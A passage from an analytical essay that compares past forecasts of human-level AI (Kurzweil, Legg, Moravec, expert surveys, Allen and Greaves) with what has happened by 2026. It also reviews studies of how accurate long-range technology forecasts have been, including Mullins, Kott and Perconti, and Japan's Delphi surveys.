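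On those steps the method did badly. The price curve flattened. He expected scientists to understand every region of the brain by about 2025, and they are nowhere near that. In that year a large team published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, and a human brain has more than a million cubic millimetres. The software models he expected by the mid-2020s did arrive, but engineers built them without copying the brain. They trained large neural networks to predict text, then trained them further on people's preferences and on problems whose answers a computer could check. The networks loosely resemble brain cells, but that idea dates from the 1940s and did not come from modern scanning.

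Kurzweil was right on the more general point that progress in AI would depend heavily on the amount of computing available. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A machine running at his figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ per second, would need more than 60 years to do them, roughly a human lifetime. This may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how to compare a brain's work with a computer's. But AI did become good at language at about the time laboratories could afford computing on that scale, mainly because they spent far more money than before, not because $1,000 bought as much computing as he had predicted.

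Kurzweil also deserves some credit for anticipating that machines could learn from text. In the 2001 essay he called it a "compelling" possibility that neural networks could learn to understand language, and that computers could then read all the world's literature and go on to gather knowledge from the web. That is a fair description of how companies trained language models twenty years later. But he considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". He gave machine reading one paragraph, then wrote at length about scans of frozen brains and robots the size of blood cells.

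## Were the experts who expected slower AI closer to the truth?

Specialists who answered surveys between 2005 and 2011 mostly expected human-level AI well after 2029, the date Kurzweil gave. They were right that it would not come in the 2010s. But AI has since advanced so far that the most sceptical answers, 2085 and "never", now look less likely than dates in the 2030s and 2040s. It is too early to tell whether the specialists or Kurzweil were closer, because AI still falls short of the broader definitions of human level.

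### Whom the surveys asked, and about what

The latest date comes from Bainbridge's 2005 survey of 26 contributors to the NBIC reports. Their median estimate for "machines that are functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085. Few of them worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* (2014). The reports' contributors included a director at the National Science Foundation and people from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Hewlett-Packard's laboratories.

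The wording of the 2085 forecast probably made its date later, because it describes an artificial brain rather than a machine that can do a brain's work. In the list that Bainbridge and Roco published, the same people expected a complete map of the brain's connections by 2050 and a description of human beliefs and desires as computational processes by 2070. If those are steps towards an artificial brain, 2085 is a natural date for it. They also expected useful software agents and AI advisers by 2025, so they did not think that all useful AI required an artificial brain.

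The most pessimistic poll took place at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006 that marked 50 years since the workshop that launched the field. Participants voted on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 50 of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years.

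Voters were more optimistic in another vote that day, on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Only 15 of 110 said "never", and 46% said within 50 years, compared with 19% in the vote on every aspect of intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), the researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested that some voters may have taken "every other aspect" to include consciousness. He also thought that many of the voters were probably students. The 41% who said "never" in the vote on every aspect of intelligence are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers believed.

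Other surveys produced earlier dates. The entrepreneur Bruce Klein collected 888 answers online in 2007. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports answers from 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (another name for human-level AI). *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) is based on 35 forms collected at a conference in Oxford. The blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012. Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies from four groups in 2012 and 2013, including 29 from the 100 most cited AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) compares the surveys' wording and results.

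| Survey | What people dated | 10% chance | 50% chance, or median date | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | Machines equivalent to the human brain | – | 2085 | – |
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 | – |
| Klein, 2007 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | – | 2030 to 2050 | – |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AI passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
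| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | AI can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI is roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, go to conferences about it and answer surveys about it. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their respondents were "an already self-selected group". The effect may be modest, though. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from AGI conferences gave 2040 as the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and those who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 2050. But 71 of the 100 did not reply, and some of them may have thought the question too silly to answer.

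Respondents were worse at foreseeing how AI would improve. Müller and Bostrom let them choose any number of approaches from a list. Cognitive science was the most popular, at 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, and the language models of the 2020s came mainly from combining these three.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, most respondents also thought an extra $100 billion a year would make little difference, moving their forecast dates by only a few years, although some forms misprinted the sum as $1 billion. Several thought the money would slow research because scholars would spend their time on grants and administration. Companies now spend far more than $100 billion a year on AI, and much of the recent progress depended on computing that only such sums could buy.

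Two people at the AGI-09 conference made better guesses, which look shrewd in 2026. One argued that Nobel-quality science might be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because the machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass. The other thought that better language processing might let a program pass a primary-school exam without being as intelligent as a child.

### Legg's and Moravec's dates

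Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had been predicting since 1999 that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), his most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg later described the forecast as log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mean divided by its mode is e^(1.5σ²), where σ measures the spread. Counting from 2010, the mean is 18 years and the mode is 15, which gives σ² ≈ 0.12 and a median of 18 × e^(−σ²/2), or about 17 years. By this calculation, the forecast gave an even chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026, with half of the probability still to come.

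Carl Shulman, a researcher, objected to the narrow range in a comment on the post, pointing out that equally capable people disagreed, among them Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. Legg replied that cognitive science was unlikely to help much. But in a 2011 interview with Kruel, Legg gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as his dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which left much more room for AI to arrive late.

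Legg's reasons are easier to test than his date. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020, and the American machine Frontier reached that speed in 2022. He thought neuroscientists studying the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would be little help to AI for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models good enough to "fill the role of cortex". Language models came close to this by about 2020, although they were not based on any of the techniques he listed.

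At the end of 2011, Shane Legg added an intermediate step to his forecast. He expected a "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, within eight years. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do each of these things, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came in 2022 and could chat, describe pictures and control a robot arm, but it could not process sound. The verdict is "late", but only by a few years. According to Frontier Voices' *shane legg*, he was still predicting in December 2025 that "minimal AGI" was probably about two years away.

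Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Vinge had relied on, predicted four generations of all-purpose robots in his 1999 book *Robot*. Robots with about the intelligence of a lizard would do simple chores by 2010, and robots that learned like a mouse would follow by 2020. Monkey-like robots would arrive by 2030 and human-like ones by 2040. The first two dates passed without any such robot in ordinary homes, although some homes had robot vacuum cleaners, which do only one job.

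AI has also developed in a different order from Moravec's schedule, which put housework first and abstract reasoning last. It learned to prove theorems before it could reliably tidy a kitchen. Moravec's 1988 observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, was a better guide than his schedule. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

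### The case against an early date

Some sceptics made only mild claims. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AI might exist within a century but thought it less likely than enthusiasts did. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves went further in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), arguing that AI would not exceed human intelligence by 2045, as Kurzweil had predicted it would.

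According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They thought people could get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and that none of these was likely by 2045.

Their premise about understanding the brain has held up. They predicted a "complexity brake", meaning that each discovery about the brain reveals more that needs explaining. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Fifteen years later, neuroscientists still cannot explain in detail how a human brain thinks, and nobody is close to copying one.

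The premise about building AI from scratch failed. Allen and Greaves argued that AI programs were brittle because each worked only within the assumptions its programmers had built in. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill in another game. This was a fair description of AI in 2011. Language models still make strange mistakes, but a single model can now write software, translate and discuss a medical scan, and nobody programmed those skills into it one by one.

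Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that superhuman AI might not require anyone to understand the brain, because people can model systems they do not understand. He was right that understanding was not required, but he expected engineers to scan brains and simulate them. Engineers instead trained networks on text, and they still cannot fully explain how those networks work.

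Kurzweil and his critics both gave brain science a central place in their forecasts and disagreed mainly about how fast it would advance. In a 2016 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser explained why it is risky to rest a long-range forecast on one way of building AI. He thought it was probably easier to predict what machines would be able to do than how engineers would make them do it, because there is a stronger economic incentive to achieve a result than to achieve it in a particular way.

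The physicist Theodore Modis disputed the exponential curves, including in a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). He argued that natural growth follows an S-shaped path, and that what looks like an endless exponential is only the early part of it. In the simplest version, a quantity *N* with a ceiling *K* grows at the rate *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*). When *N* is 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the exponential rate, *rN*, so the two paths are almost impossible to tell apart. At half the ceiling, it grows at half the exponential rate.

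Modis was right about several of the curves that Kurzweil relied on, including the price of computing. But AI kept improving because companies spent more, used many processors at once and found better training methods. The S-curve argument shows that growth must stop somewhere, but not whether it will stop below human level. Forecasters cannot tell from early data either, because those data contain almost no information about *K*, the level at which growth stops.

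From about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked around ten AI specialists how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, covering the whole distance would take 200 years. The question was sensible, because specialists know more about the past than the future, but the calculation assumes a steady pace, and that assumption failed. Neural networks transformed speech and image recognition in the next few years, although only one of the six specialists who commented on the pace had thought progress was speeding up.

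### What 95 predictions had in common

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, had collected them. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If someone had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

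The experts disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala detected no benefit from expertise. They also tested a popular joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

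The comparison of experts with non-experts contained a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts reported that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded each person's type of argument as showing who was an expert, and both men agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, AGI researchers and futurists tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. Predicted dates therefore do vary with expertise, but this doesn't show whose dates are more accurate.

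The cluster at 16 to 25 years does not depend on that column, since it contains 34 of all 95 predictions (36%). The resemblance to failed predictions is less informative than it looks, because the failed group was bound to consist mostly of short-range predictions. A prediction made in 1980 for 2040, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

Published predictions may also make specialists look more optimistic than they were, because those who think human-level AI is close may be more likely to publish a date. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show adult human intelligence. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, and fewer than a third expected it by 1992.

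The latest people to say AI is 20 years away may be right, despite the joke that it always is. Someone who said "16 to 25 years" in 2010 meant 2026 to 2035, which is a reasonable range today. Past failed forecasts are a reason for wider error bars, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended. They pointed out that experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, whereas nobody learns whether a date for human-level AI was right until decades later.

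A good reputation doesn't identify the right forecaster either. Armstrong and colleagues compared the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI in the 1960s. The scientists had far better credentials, and their proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time, but Dreyfus's pessimism proved much more accurate. Sceptics could cite that record for decades, and it gave readers good reason to believe Allen and Greaves. But it provided little evidence about whether neural networks would improve once they had enough data and computing power.

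### Which dates have passed

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate all of human intelligence (six of 123 voters at AI@50) | By 2016 | Not happened |
| All-purpose robots do chores, then learn from experience (Moravec) | 2010 and 2020 | Not happened |
| One system learns vision, hearing, movement and language (Legg) | End of 2019 | Late |
| AI passes the Turing test (even odds, AGI-09) | 2040 | Early for five-minute conversations; open for longer ones |
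| AI reaches roughly human level (even odds, Legg) | 2028 | Open |
| AI matches people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming (even odds, Kruel) | 2035 | Open, with much of the mathematics and programming done |
| AI can do most professions (even odds, Müller and Bostrom) | 2040 | Open |
| AI does not exceed human intelligence (Allen and Greaves) | Until 2045 | Open |
| AI can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks (even odds, Sandberg and Bostrom) | 2050 | Open |
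| Machines are equivalent to a human brain (median, Bainbridge) | 2085 | Open |

The 10% dates of 2020, 2022 and 2025 have also passed, but this hardly counts against the forecasts. If the probabilities were right, there was a 90% chance that the forecast event would not happen by each date.

Progress in mathematics was especially hard to foresee. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which takes work and money and is fairly predictable, from insight, which is not. Their example of insight was solving famous mathematical problems, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve one. AI has since settled several such problems.

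AI agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A forecaster who thought in 2011 that such abilities were a century away was badly wrong. But a forecast of 2050 for AI that can do virtually all cognitive work could still prove right, or even too early.

### Why people disagree about how close it is

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Kruel's definition requires AI to match people at only four technical subjects, and allows it to do so unevenly. By that standard, human-level AI is close, and some people would say it is here. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition includes common sense and social skills, and Müller and Bostrom's covers the work of nurses and electricians as well as programmers. Legg predicted in 2009 that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it, and some of them could do so honestly because the definitions differ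 so much.

It is harder to agree on what success in mathematics implies for other work. Sandberg and Bostrom asked people to name a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. One answer included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, and another was an AI that could do AI research as well as a person. AI has arguably reached the first milestone but not the second, so two people who agree on the facts can still expect human-level AI at very different dates.

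Mathematics may be a special case because computers can check proofs, so companies can train a model on millions of problems and use every mistake to improve it. It is harder to check whether a research question was worth asking or an experiment was well chosen. If that is the main obstacle, progress may be much slower in research, management and other work where success is hard to define. But companies also train models on people's judgements, so automatic checking may not be essential.

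## Which kinds of technology forecast hold up best?

In most large studies of past technology forecasts, forecasts about computing and communications came true more often than forecasts about transport, energy or materials. Forecasts that extended a measured trend did better than expert opinion, though the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Findings conflict on whether accuracy falls over longer horizons. Overall success rates vary from about a third to about three quarters, largely because the graders counted different things as success.

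### What each study counted

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, a poor result for events considered very likely.

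*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covered about 300 forecasts and used a stricter test of timing. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a device predicted in 1990 to appear in 2000 had to appear between 1997 and 2003.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. The documents covered technology, population, economics, energy and natural resources. Researchers could determine the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35%) succeeded.

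Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sets of publications, one of which was a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists each graded the forecasts in their own fields, giving partial credit where a technology did only some of what the forecaster had expected. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

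Japan has the largest collection of technology forecasts. Its government has surveyed experts about the next 30 years roughly every five years since 1971, using the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions again after seeing the group's first answers. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels reviewed the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys and found that about 70% had come true at least partly.

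| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The event came within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435, made at least ten years ahead | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in 1990–2000 for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere in the world | 76%, with part marks |
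| Yokoo | 4,320, made in 1971–1992 | A panel judged the topic at least partly realised | About 70% |

The gap between the army scientists' 76% and Mullins's 35% is smaller than it looks, because Kott and Perconti judged forecasts more leniently. They counted a technology as available if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any country. They argued that adoption depends on markets and wars, which technology forecasters should not have to predict. They also accepted anything that existed "in 2020 or earlier", so a technology that arrived 15 years early counted as a success, though it would usually fail under the 30% rule.

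The Japanese figure depends heavily on partial successes. The Institute for Future Technology, in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the position 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

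The panels could be generous with the mark "partly realised". At the end of 2009 they gave it to AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, to space tourism around the Earth, and to an explanation of ageing that doctors could use in anti-ageing treatment.

The falling share of full successes may reflect changes in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting by Japanese experts. About 24% of the topics in the 1971 survey had early predicted dates, compared with under 2% in 1992. The share of topics about widespread use, which are harder to fulfil completely, rose from 19% to 27%. The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reviewed 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and again found about 70% at least partly realised. Those topics included 147 that the earlier review had marked as failures.

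### Why computing forecasts did better

The most consistent finding is that forecasts about computing are more accurate than others. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications on Kahn and Wiener's list were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti gave an average score of 0.87 to forecasts about collecting, processing and disrupting information, and 0.65 to those about weapons, armour and vehicles. Sensors scored 0.95, while weapons aimed at visible targets scored 0.50. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20, even on the stricter of their two tests. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but their data did not explain why.

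In Japan's surveys, a high share of information technology forecasts came fully true. Forecasts about medicine and the environment did well only when the panels also counted partial successes, and those about transport and energy did badly on both measures. NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, suggests that transport and energy depend more on large-scale planning, which governments have to keep revising.

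Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that projecting the pace of the 1960s forward would have greatly overestimated change in materials, transport and drugs. Electronics was the one area where this method would have predicted too little change.

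Part of information technology's advantage may come from the field's growth rather than the forecasters' skill. Almost all the items on such lists predict that something new will happen, so a forecaster who is equally hopeful about every field will look accurate in whichever one booms, as information technology did from the 1960s onwards. To separate skill from growth, a grader would need a list of the important inventions that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti recognised the lack of such a list as perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study and others like it.

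The forecasts of the 2000s broadly fit the pattern, since the NBIC contributors did best on information processing. But none of ISTAG's claims about software acting for its user came true by 2010, even though that is also computing. A reliable trend seems to matter more than the field, since chips were on a measurable trend in 2001 and the ability to understand speech in a noisy room was not.

### How far ahead, and by what method

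Fye and colleagues found that two of the nine attributes they tested, method and horizon, significantly affected accuracy. The success rate fell from 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 14% for longer ones. Longer forecasts did worse even though the 30% rule allows them a larger error, which is six years on a 20-year forecast compared with 1.5 years on a five-year forecast.

Mullins found no such decline within the longer range. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond 20. The study had no short-range forecasts, so success rates could still fall between short and long horizons. Its long-range technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, well above the earlier 14%, even though the same team used the same rule in both studies. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference, so neither number is a general success rate for long-range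 forecasts.

Armstrong's volunteers graded Kurzweil's forecasts as less accurate the further ahead they looked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts were also less accurate when forecasting three to five years ahead than one or two. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that this decline was smaller than people often assume.

Long-range forecasts can also hide a lack of progress. The Japanese experts of 1977 expected that by 1993 there would be a way to prevent cancer from spreading. In 1982 two panels gave 1999 and 2003, in 1987 they gave 2002 and 2005, and in 1992 they gave 2007 and 2011. Each time, the forecast date was 15 to 21 years away. The question was important, since most cancer deaths come from the spread of the disease, and the experts knew the subject well.

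On method, Mullins's results look decisive at first:

| Method | Successes | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Extending trends described in words | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

The last column weakens the comparison. The figure for expert opinion comes almost entirely from one 1964 survey by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, so we can't tell a bad method from a badly designed survey. The numerical trends come mostly from three documents with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. Without the most accurate of these, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, the rate for numerical trends falls to about 37%, level with the rate for models. Mullins also tried and failed to build a statistical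 model to predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes.

Still, Fye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about numbers and opinions, as did several older studies of business forecasts that Mullins cites. In one, experts who adjusted statistical forecasts made them less accurate. Another researcher found that averaging separate opinions worked better than asking a group to agree.

Delphi surveys keep experts apart to reduce the influence of group discussion, but they still pull answers towards the middle. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions brought opinions closer together, especially about dates. The group's answer can still be wrong. In a Japanese survey taken just before February 1997, the median expert expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists in Scotland then announced that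 they had already done it, with Dolly the sheep. Some of the experts may have expected this, but the median would not show their answers.

### What the wording changes

Gordon and Helmer's experts forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. Muehlhauser lists three things this could mean: one universal vaccine, one vaccine against several germs, or a set of widely used vaccines against common diseases. Doctors had offered vaccines against individual diseases for decades before 1964, so on the loosest reading the forecast was already true when the experts made it. Experts in the same survey forecast that soldiers would be using a light rocket weapon by 1984, although American troops had carried the bazooka since 1942.

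Even when wrong, an exact forecast is much easier to learn from than a vague one. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The forecast missed its date but succeeds under the 30% rule, because its error of about five years is within what the rule allows for a 28-year horizon. Readers can see both results and decide which matters, which they can't do with a forecast of "reliable" weather predictions.

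It is less clear whether specific forecasts come true more often. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but had similar success rates. Mullins's researchers needed at least moderate interpretation for 41% of their forecasts. Raw success rates will tend to favour vague forecasts because more outcomes can be counted as fulfilling them, especially by a lenient grader. Kott and Perconti dealt with this by leaving out statements such as "growing role of information".

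A forecast's choice of verb can matter more than its amount of detail. Mullins gives the example of flying cars, which existed by 2010 but were not commonplace then and still aren't. Kurzweil's translating telephone was also late if judged by ordinary use, but it would have received at least partial credit under Kott and Perconti's rule because limited apps existed in 2009.

By these standards, the forecasters of the 2000s do not seem to have been unusually bad. ISTAG's on-time rate was 19%, the Internet of Things roadmap's was 33%, and the NBIC survey's was 36%. Only ISTAG's is far below Mullins's 35%, and its stories described things in ordinary daily use, which is a demanding standard. If late arrivals and substitutes count, the three rates rise to between 64% and 71%, close to the Japanese 70%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Japanese figure includes partial successes,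 which are not the same as late ones.

### From cheaper parts to a changed society

A technology's existence and its ordinary use are two stages in a longer chain. A component gets cheaper, which lets engineers build a new capability. People then adopt it, and if enough of them do, society changes. Forecasts of later stages should be less reliable, because each stage depends on the earlier ones and adds its own obstacles.

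The more steps a forecast depends on, the less likely it is to be right, even if the forecaster judges each step equally well. If each step has an 80% chance of happening on time once the previous one has, a forecast about the component is right 80% of the time, one about the capability 64% (0.8²), one about adoption 51% (0.8³), and one about society 41% (0.8⁴). These figures are too low where people can reach the same result by another route, as Carmen did when ride-hailing replaced the shared commute.

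Online services and solar power have forecasts at every step. The Japanese ones come from the surveys that Yokoo describes.

| Step | Online services | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Gordon Moore, 1975: the number of components on a chip will double about every two years. It did, for decades. | Japanese experts, 1977: efficient solar cells will cost a thousandth as much by 1995. Panel prices fell by roughly 90%. |
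| Capability | Japanese experts, 1971: people in Japan will have direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. Some had it by the early 1980s. | Japanese experts, 1971: a solar-cell material will convert over 20% of sunlight by 1984. It came at about that time. |
| Adoption | Japanese experts, 1987: a nationwide system for exchanging second-hand goods will be in wide use by 1994. Yahoo's Japanese auction site opened in 1999. | International Energy Agency, 2009: the world will have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030. It passed that in 2016. |
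| Society | Kurzweil, 1999: most teaching and meetings will take place at a distance by 2019. They did not. | President Carter, 1979: the United States should get 20% of its energy from the sun by 2000. All renewables together supplied about 6%. |

For online services, the errors grow as the scheme predicts. The component trend held, the capability came early, adoption was at least five years late, and the social change had not happened by its forecast date. The Japanese experts of 1971 described much of what people would use the internet for, including a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels, though they could not have named the internet itself.

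Solar power does not follow the pattern. The experts were right about the capability but far too optimistic about its price, which comes earlier in the chain. Panels did fall to less than 1% of their 1977 cost by the mid-2020s, but this happened decades later than predicted. The energy agency was then much too pessimistic about adoption, because it underestimated how far prices would keep falling and how much governments would spend. Carter's figure is the weakest entry in the table because it was a goal, not a forecast.

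The solar forecasts also went wrong by naming a material. The 1987 and 1992 surveys specified large panels that would convert more than 20% of sunlight using amorphous silicon, a thin coating without a crystal structure. These never reached the market. The survey published in 2010 dropped the material and specified only cheap, thin panels of that efficiency. Cheap panels of ordinary crystalline silicon have since exceeded 20%. This fits Muehlhauser's view that a capability is easier to forecast than the particular solution that provides it.

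The Japanese surveys provide a better test of the scheme because they classed each topic as explaining something, developing it, putting it to practical use, or spreading it widely. In support of the scheme, the Institute for Future Technology found that topics about widespread use often ended up as partial successes because they depended on social conditions. But many forecasts fail before adoption becomes an issue. When topics failed completely, technical difficulty was the most common reason overall and accounted for more than 75% of the failures in medicine. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction.

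The scheme is most useful as a warning about what a forecast leaves out. Someone who predicts a social change from a falling price also makes two unstated forecasts, one about capability and one about adoption. Two cases chosen in hindsight cannot establish that errors always grow at each step.

### Which forecasts get graded, and by whom

A study can grade only forecasts that have survived and can be dated and checked. People remember bold predictions that came true and ones that failed absurdly, so a collection of famous forecasts may be biased in either direction. The Japanese reviews avoid this bias best, because their panels went back to complete surveys instead of picking memorable topics. Albright's panel also graded a complete list of forecasts, but it covered only one list.

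Mullins's 35% success rate covers only 435 of the 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, because researchers lacked the time or information to settle the rest. The true rate would be 20% if all the unsettled forecasts failed and 63% if they all succeeded. It is probably nowhere near either extreme, but 35% is less certain than it looks. Kott and Perconti searched widely for forecasts about 2020, then removed any that were vague, secret, or about naval, air, nuclear, chemical or biological warfare. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, which made the remaining statements easier to grade but more definite than their writers had intended.

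Graders' own interests and habits can affect their verdicts. The futurist Andy Hines reports that he, his colleagues and another futurist were each about 67% accurate, and says he found rereading Albright's results sobering. Panels can also be biased if their members belong to the community that made the forecasts. NISTEP organised the panels that graded the Japanese surveys, and army scientists graded forecasts about the kind of equipment their employer develops. Mullins handled this problem better, because a senior analyst checked each verdict and the researchers recorded their evidence so that others could repeat the work.

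None of the studies properly accounts for forecasts that were easy to get right. Doing so would require a baseline made at the same time as the forecasts, such as a straight-line projection or a poll of educated people, but few such baselines exist for old forecasts. Fye and Mullins both compared success rates with random guessing, but Muehlhauser found their versions of a random guess unconvincing. It is hard to define a random forecast about solar cells, for example.

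Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but still concluded that it was "difficult to learn much of value" from old long-range forecasts. He said the forecasters had seldom given probabilities and had little reason to aim for accuracy, because hardly anyone had planned to check their work. He also doubted comparisons between methods, because nobody had assigned the methods at random to the same questions. His scepticism seems right about exact percentages and the ranking of methods. It has less force against the finding that computing forecasts held up better than others, which appeared in studies with different forecasters, countries and grading rules.

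A forecast can also change its own outcome. Governments commission forecasts to decide what to fund, so a confident prediction may attract the money that makes it come true. John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, describes the opposite effect, in which decision makers act to prevent an unwelcome outcome and so make the forecast wrong. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) treats accuracy as desirable but not essential to a successful forecast.

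Funding alone does not seem to have been enough to make forecasts come true. Japanese ministries had a great deal of control over transport and energy, yet forecasts in those fields did worst. According to a 1975 forecast, NASA's relay satellites would handle data at gigabit rates by 2000. NASA built the satellites, but in 2000 they were still handling hundreds of megabits a second.

None of the large studies measured the effect directly. In *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2012) asked experts who had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises how much they thought the work had influenced policy. Their impressions are useful, but they cannot show what would have happened to the same technologies without a forecast. Finding that out would require comparing the topics in a survey with similar ones that its organisers had considered and left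 out.

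## Whose forecasts about AI have proved calibrated?

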